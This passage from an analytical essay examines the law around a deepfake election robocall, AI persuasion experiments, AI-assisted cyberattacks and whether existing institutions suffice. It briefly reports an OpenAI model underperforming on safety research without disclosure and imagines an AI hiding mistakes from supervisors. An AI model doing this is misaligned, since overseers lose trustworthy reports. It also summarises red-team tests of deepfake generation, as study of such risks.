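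Kramer did not take part. He appears to have avoided the people trying to serve him with the papers, and he did not attend the hearing. A defendant who fails to respond is taken to have conceded the facts alleged, which allows the court to decide the case by default. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended holding him liable on four claims:

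- attempting to intimidate or coerce voters, under the Voting Rights Act
- using an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent, under the TCPA
- leaving out the identifying details that New Hampshire requires in recorded political messages
- misrepresenting the origin of a political call, also under New Hampshire law

The three voters had all realised that the call was fake, and they all voted. They could recover damages anyway because the TCPA and the state laws set fixed sums, which came to $2,500 each. The magistrate judge tripled this to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The same sum for each of the 9,581 calls would be about $72 million, but only three people sued, so the total was $22,500. The court entered judgment that November and issued an injunction against further calls of this kind, but Kramer has refused to pay.

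The judgment is a weak precedent, partly because nobody argued Kramer's side. Courts also disagree about whether private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, and the magistrate judge assumed that they could without deciding the question. An earlier ruling in the same lawsuit is more useful because the calling companies contested the issue. The court held that a deepfake robocall could plausibly count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters, even without an open threat. Other courts may find that ruling persuasive, but a trial court's decision does not bind them.

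### Will the phone rules last?

The FCC's 2024 AI ruling became less secure after *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). The Supreme Court held that federal trial courts hearing TCPA cases do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute. They must interpret it themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. A judge could now decide that an AI voice is not "artificial", although this seems unlikely given the word's ordinary meaning.

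An exemption for political calls would do more damage. On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to cellphones using an artificial or prerecorded voice, "including an AI-generated voice", without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) opened the request to public comment four days later. The group proposed that these calls meet the same conditions that already apply to landlines. Its president, David McIntosh, argued that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a message about a package delivery, which the FCC already exempts.

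Kramer's call would still have been illegal under this proposal because of the false number. But the current consent rule is easier to enforce than a law against deception, because an AI-voice call to a cellphone is unlawful without the recipient's consent, and nobody has to work out whether the message is true. With the exemption, investigators would have to find the deceptive calls among a large number of lawful ones. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

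The FCC did not grant the request before the midterms. A spokesperson told Reuters on 19 October that there were "zero plans" to act, and Token Runner found no decision on the docket as of 28 October, six days before the election. Neither amounts to a refusal. A later commission could grant a similar request, which would leave the 2024 ruling formally intact but remove most of its effect on political calls.

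An exemption for political calls alone would invite the same objection that succeeded in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). In that case, the Supreme Court struck out the TCPA's exception for calls collecting government-backed debt because it favoured one kind of speech over others, and left the general ban standing.

### Deepfakes that are not phone calls

Neither phone law applies to online videos or television ads, and Congress had still set no standard for political deepfakes as of October 2026 (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*).

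One of Walker's cases contrasts with the FCC's letter to Lingo. In August 2026 Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin posted an AI-generated video in which his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, says she wants to take advantage of as much corruption as possible, which she had never said. Her lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, and he replied with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist". Lingo could not have responded to the FCC that way, because other carriers could have cut Lingo off.

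About 31 states regulate political deepfakes, and at least 28 require disclosure of AI-generated content. Texas goes further and bans some AI-made ads in the 30 days before an election. In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the state's Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint over ads that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Her opponent's campaign removed the ads but called them "obvious parody". Goodwin had to argue that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting.

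These laws have conflicted with the First Amendment over parody. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge struck down two California laws from 2024. The lead plaintiff had made a spoof campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. One law banned distributing deceptive AI content about candidates in the run-up to an election, and the judge held that it violated free speech. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content, and he found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A court has also struck down Hawaii's election-deepfake law, according to Token Runner.

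The many state disclosure laws may survive these rulings even though California's ban failed, because requiring a label restricts speech less than a ban does. But the decision about platforms points to an important difference from the New Hampshire case. The FCC got results by pressuring the companies that carried the calls, whereas Section 230 makes it hard for a state to pressure the companies that host a video.

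### Was existing law enough?

Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the law already prohibited what Kramer did. Every claim and charge against him could also have been brought if he had used an impressionist. The one new legal step, the AI ruling, was not needed because existing law already covered recorded messages. Officials also had a starting point for enforcement because they could trace the call and the FCC had authority over the companies that carried it.

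Much of that enforcement depended on his using the phone. If he had posted the same clip from an anonymous social media account, regulators could not have fined him for false caller ID, applied the consent rule for calls or threatened a carrier. Prosecutors and voters could still have tried the laws against voter suppression and intimidation, which do not depend on the telephone, but in this case those laws produced an acquittal and a judgment nobody contested.

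Even for phone calls, existing law did better at changing how companies behave than at punishing the person responsible. Kramer did have to stand trial on 11 felony charges, which may deter other consultants with a business and a reputation in the United States. But a caller overseas would probably never have faced trial, leaving American officials little to do except press the carriers.

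## How far the lessons carry over to more capable AI

The phone network was one of several features that made Kramer's robocall manageable, and a future misuse of AI may lack some or all of them.

### What made the robocall manageable

Six features mattered:

- Investigators could identify a human author. Fines, charges and lawsuits all need a defendant, and the spoofing law needs one with a wrongful aim.
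- The calls had to pass through phone companies, which served as a point of control. Their records led back to Kramer, and the FCC could threaten to have Lingo cut off.
- The harm was visible within hours, because confused voters started ringing Kathy Sullivan. Officials cannot respond to something nobody has noticed.
- Everyone heard one fixed message, so a single public statement could correct it. The recording also gave every investigator the same piece of evidence.
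- The calls went out on a Sunday evening and the polls opened on Tuesday, which left a full day for the correction.
- A rule already covered the channel, so officials did not have to wait for a legislature.

Some of these features came from Kramer's choices rather than from the phone network. If he had called on the morning of the vote, for example, there would have been little time for a correction. So even another robocall could be harder to handle than this one.

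### Chatbots that argue back

Kramer played everyone the same recording, but AI can also hold a different conversation with each voter. Two studies published in December 2025 tested how persuasive such conversations are.

The larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They instructed 19 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The effect is the difference between participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

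| What participants received | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 | 6.9 |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| A conversation with any of the models, told only to be as persuasive as possible | 8.3 |
| The same, but told to use facts and evidence | 10.6 |
| The most persuasive combination of methods (estimate) | 15.9 |
| The same combination, among people who disagreed at the start (estimate) | 26.1 |

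A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o was still there, which is roughly three or four points.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing the models to use facts worked better than asking them to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and giving them personal details about the participant added less than half a point. But the instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o received it, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

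In the Nature study, researchers recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became slightly more supportive, and opponents shifted towards that candidate by a larger amount. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The same pattern appeared in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

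A campaign of such conversations would lack most of what made the New Hampshire robocall manageable. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination makes 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Ten thousand conversations, about as many as Kramer's calls, would contain about 67,000 inaccurate claims scattered across private chats, which officials could not correct in one statement. Correcting every error would still leave part of the problem, because accurate claims can also mislead by omission, as David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AIhub.

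People would also be unlikely to raise the alarm. The people who rang Sullivan were annoyed, but a voter who changes their mind after a polite chat with an AI has nothing to report. The FCC's 2024 ruling would cover an AI that argued with voters over the phone, but not a chatbot on a website, and persuading people is generally legal anyway.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effects would be this large in a real campaign. The Science participants were paid to take part, and those in the Nature study knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues ask whether people would sit through long political conversations with an AI outside a survey. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution applies here too, and it helps explain how a chatbot can shift opinions by ten points in an experiment when ordinary campaign contact has about zero effect in the field.

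A later paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), goes beyond opinions and reports sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition. But participants were asked to sign straight after the conversation, while a voter has to remember the argument for days and then go to a polling place. The experiments are strong evidence that current AI can persuade a willing listener, but much weaker evidence that it can swing an election.

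### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, have already caused harm outside experiments. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. For a while the warning looked like another false alarm. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that no rise in attacks had yet been observed to match the record number of security fixes software makers were issuing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November.

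Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. So the calm was probably ending just as Martin first described it. An attack enters the record only after its victim discovers and reports it, so a record that shows few attacks can be out of date.

According to the NCSC, as reported in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were using software originally designed to help organisations test their own defences. The agency said the agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failure at once and cost little to run. But they exploit no new kinds of weakness, their noisiness makes them easy to detect for now, and standard security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen.

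Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The commission then received 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times September's daily rate.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" AI-assisted, and gives no count. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies, so reports can rise faster than attacks. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms. They are consistent with the NCSC's account, though they are poor evidence of how much AI contributed.

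These attacks are harder to manage than the robocall in almost every respect on the New Hampshire list. They have human authors, but a hacker working for a foreign government is unlikely ever to stand trial in Britain or Japan, and the FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups as well as criminals use Artex, the most prominent of the tools. An agent changes its approach when an attempt fails, so defenders have no fixed message to rebut. Companies in Japan must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, but they may discover it late. Nobody can take back personal data once it has leaked, whereas New Hampshire was able to correct Kramer's message before the vote.

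Hacking was already illegal, but the law did little good without a defendant the authorities could reach.

### The developer as a point of control

As AI does more of the work, the company that runs the model becomes an obvious place to stop misuse. In some ways it is better able to do this than a phone company, because it can see what its customers ask for. Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, but legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories.

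Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, also tested whether AI tools would make fake election material. Every tool produced something convincing, such as a picture of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box. When they repeated the image tests in October 2026, ChatGPT had improved and responded with cartoons. Meta AI had got worse and produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. In another case, a tool from the video company Runway replaced the requested ballots with ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini then put the ballots back.

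The carelessness that Consumer Reports found among voice-cloning companies also exists among much larger AI developers. Phone carriers can refuse calls from a careless carrier, but AI companies have no equivalent power.

The developer largely loses control when attackers download an open model and run it themselves. The developer then has no account to suspend and no record of requests to give investigators. The attackers can also remove the model's safeguards or retrain it. Hackenburg and colleagues showed how well retraining can work. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o released in August 2024.

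The NCSC linked the autumn attacks to both cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. When an attacker uses a reseller, the developer still runs the model and may notice the misuse, but cannot identify the attacker from the account. With an open model, the remaining controls are mostly in the networks an attack crosses and the systems it tries to enter.

### Harm with no wrongdoer

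All of these cases still involve someone who wants to do harm. In November 2026, OpenAI reported a different kind of case, in which one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

In such a case, nobody orders the harmful act as Steve Kramer ordered the robocall. Fines and prison sentences cannot deter a model, and it is unclear whom a law requiring intent to defraud would apply to. The developer could still be liable for negligence, but someone would first have to notice the problem, and the developer is both the most likely to notice it and the one with the most to lose by disclosing it. The New Hampshire case offers little guidance here, because its victims heard the calls themselves and could complain to someone other than the person responsible.

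### What small incidents can tell us

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a general case for relying on existing institutions. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They also argue that a model often has too little context to identify a harmful request. For example, the same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put most defences outside the model, for instance in email filters, and aim for resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it. They think restrictions on who can have powerful AI would be difficult to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies.

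The autumn attacks support much of this. The NCSC's advice was to do the basics properly, and open models had already put part of the problem beyond any developer's control. But resilience takes time to build and the attacks rose quickly, so organisations may not fix old weaknesses before the harm arrives. According to Martin, the NCSC's David Chismon thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable.

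*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position, recommending adaptation as a complement to controls on which systems companies build and release, partly because those controls become less practical as the number of developers grows. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can do this by avoiding the harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects.

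Bernardi and colleagues' three categories, avoidance, defence and remedy, help to show when adaptation is enough. In New Hampshire, the threat of prosecution might make the next consultant avoid such a scheme, the state's warning was a defence, and the court ordered damages as a remedy. None of these worked perfectly, but the remaining harm was tolerable. Adaptation is riskier when a single failure would be intolerable or impossible to remedy. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, and success with the first does not guarantee success with the other two.

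Other writers doubt that small, recoverable incidents reveal much about severe ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work against a disaster that would end or permanently cripple civilisation, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. On this view, a long record of handling minor deepfakes well would not rule out failing to prevent such a disaster.

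This objection is strong when the severe harm works differently from the small one, and weaker when it is the same harm on a larger scale. Handling one robocall well is decent evidence about handling ten, since the same carriers and laws would be involved, but it is hardly any evidence about handling an AI system that hides its mistakes from the people supervising it.

Part of the difficulty is that people choose analogies that suit their conclusions. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors and Why They Matter for Policy* (2023). He examined what each implies for policy and warned against adopting one without considering those implications. In the arguments around the robocall, Blumenthal compared AI models to drugs, which makes a licence seem natural, and McIntosh compared a political call to a notice about a package,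 which makes the consent rule seem petty. Comparing a chatbot to a robocall is also loaded, because it suggests that caller ID and consent are the main issues.

### How much should a quiet year reassure us?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the same good news can matter a lot for one risk and hardly at all for another.

Suppose someone in January 2024 thinks there is a 50% chance that election deepfakes are a serious danger. If they are, this person gives a quiet 2024 a probability of 0.5. If they are not, a quiet year is much more likely, at 0.95. The year then turns out quiet. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of serious danger:

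(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.34

Belief in the danger falls from 50% to about 34%, which is a substantial change.

Now take a different risk, such as AI systems that seriously undermine human oversight, again starting at 50%. Perhaps the danger would appear only in more capable systems, so that even if it is real, a quiet year has a probability of 0.90. The probability without the danger is still 0.95:

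(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

Belief in this risk barely changes. Five quiet years in a row, treated as independent evidence, would lower it only to about 43%, whereas they would lower belief in the first risk to about 4%.

How much we can learn from a quiet year depends on how likely such a year would be if the danger were real. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to build up gradually, so they have reason to think a serious danger would give early signs. Someone who expects the first serious failure to come without warning should put that probability close to 0.95, and would then learn almost nothing from quiet years.

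An alarming incident is weak evidence of a serious danger if it was likely to happen anyway. In 2024, at least one cloned-voice robocall was quite likely whether or not deepfakes seriously threatened elections, since it took only one consultant with $500 and a voter list. The New Hampshire call should therefore not have raised anyone's estimate of the danger by much.
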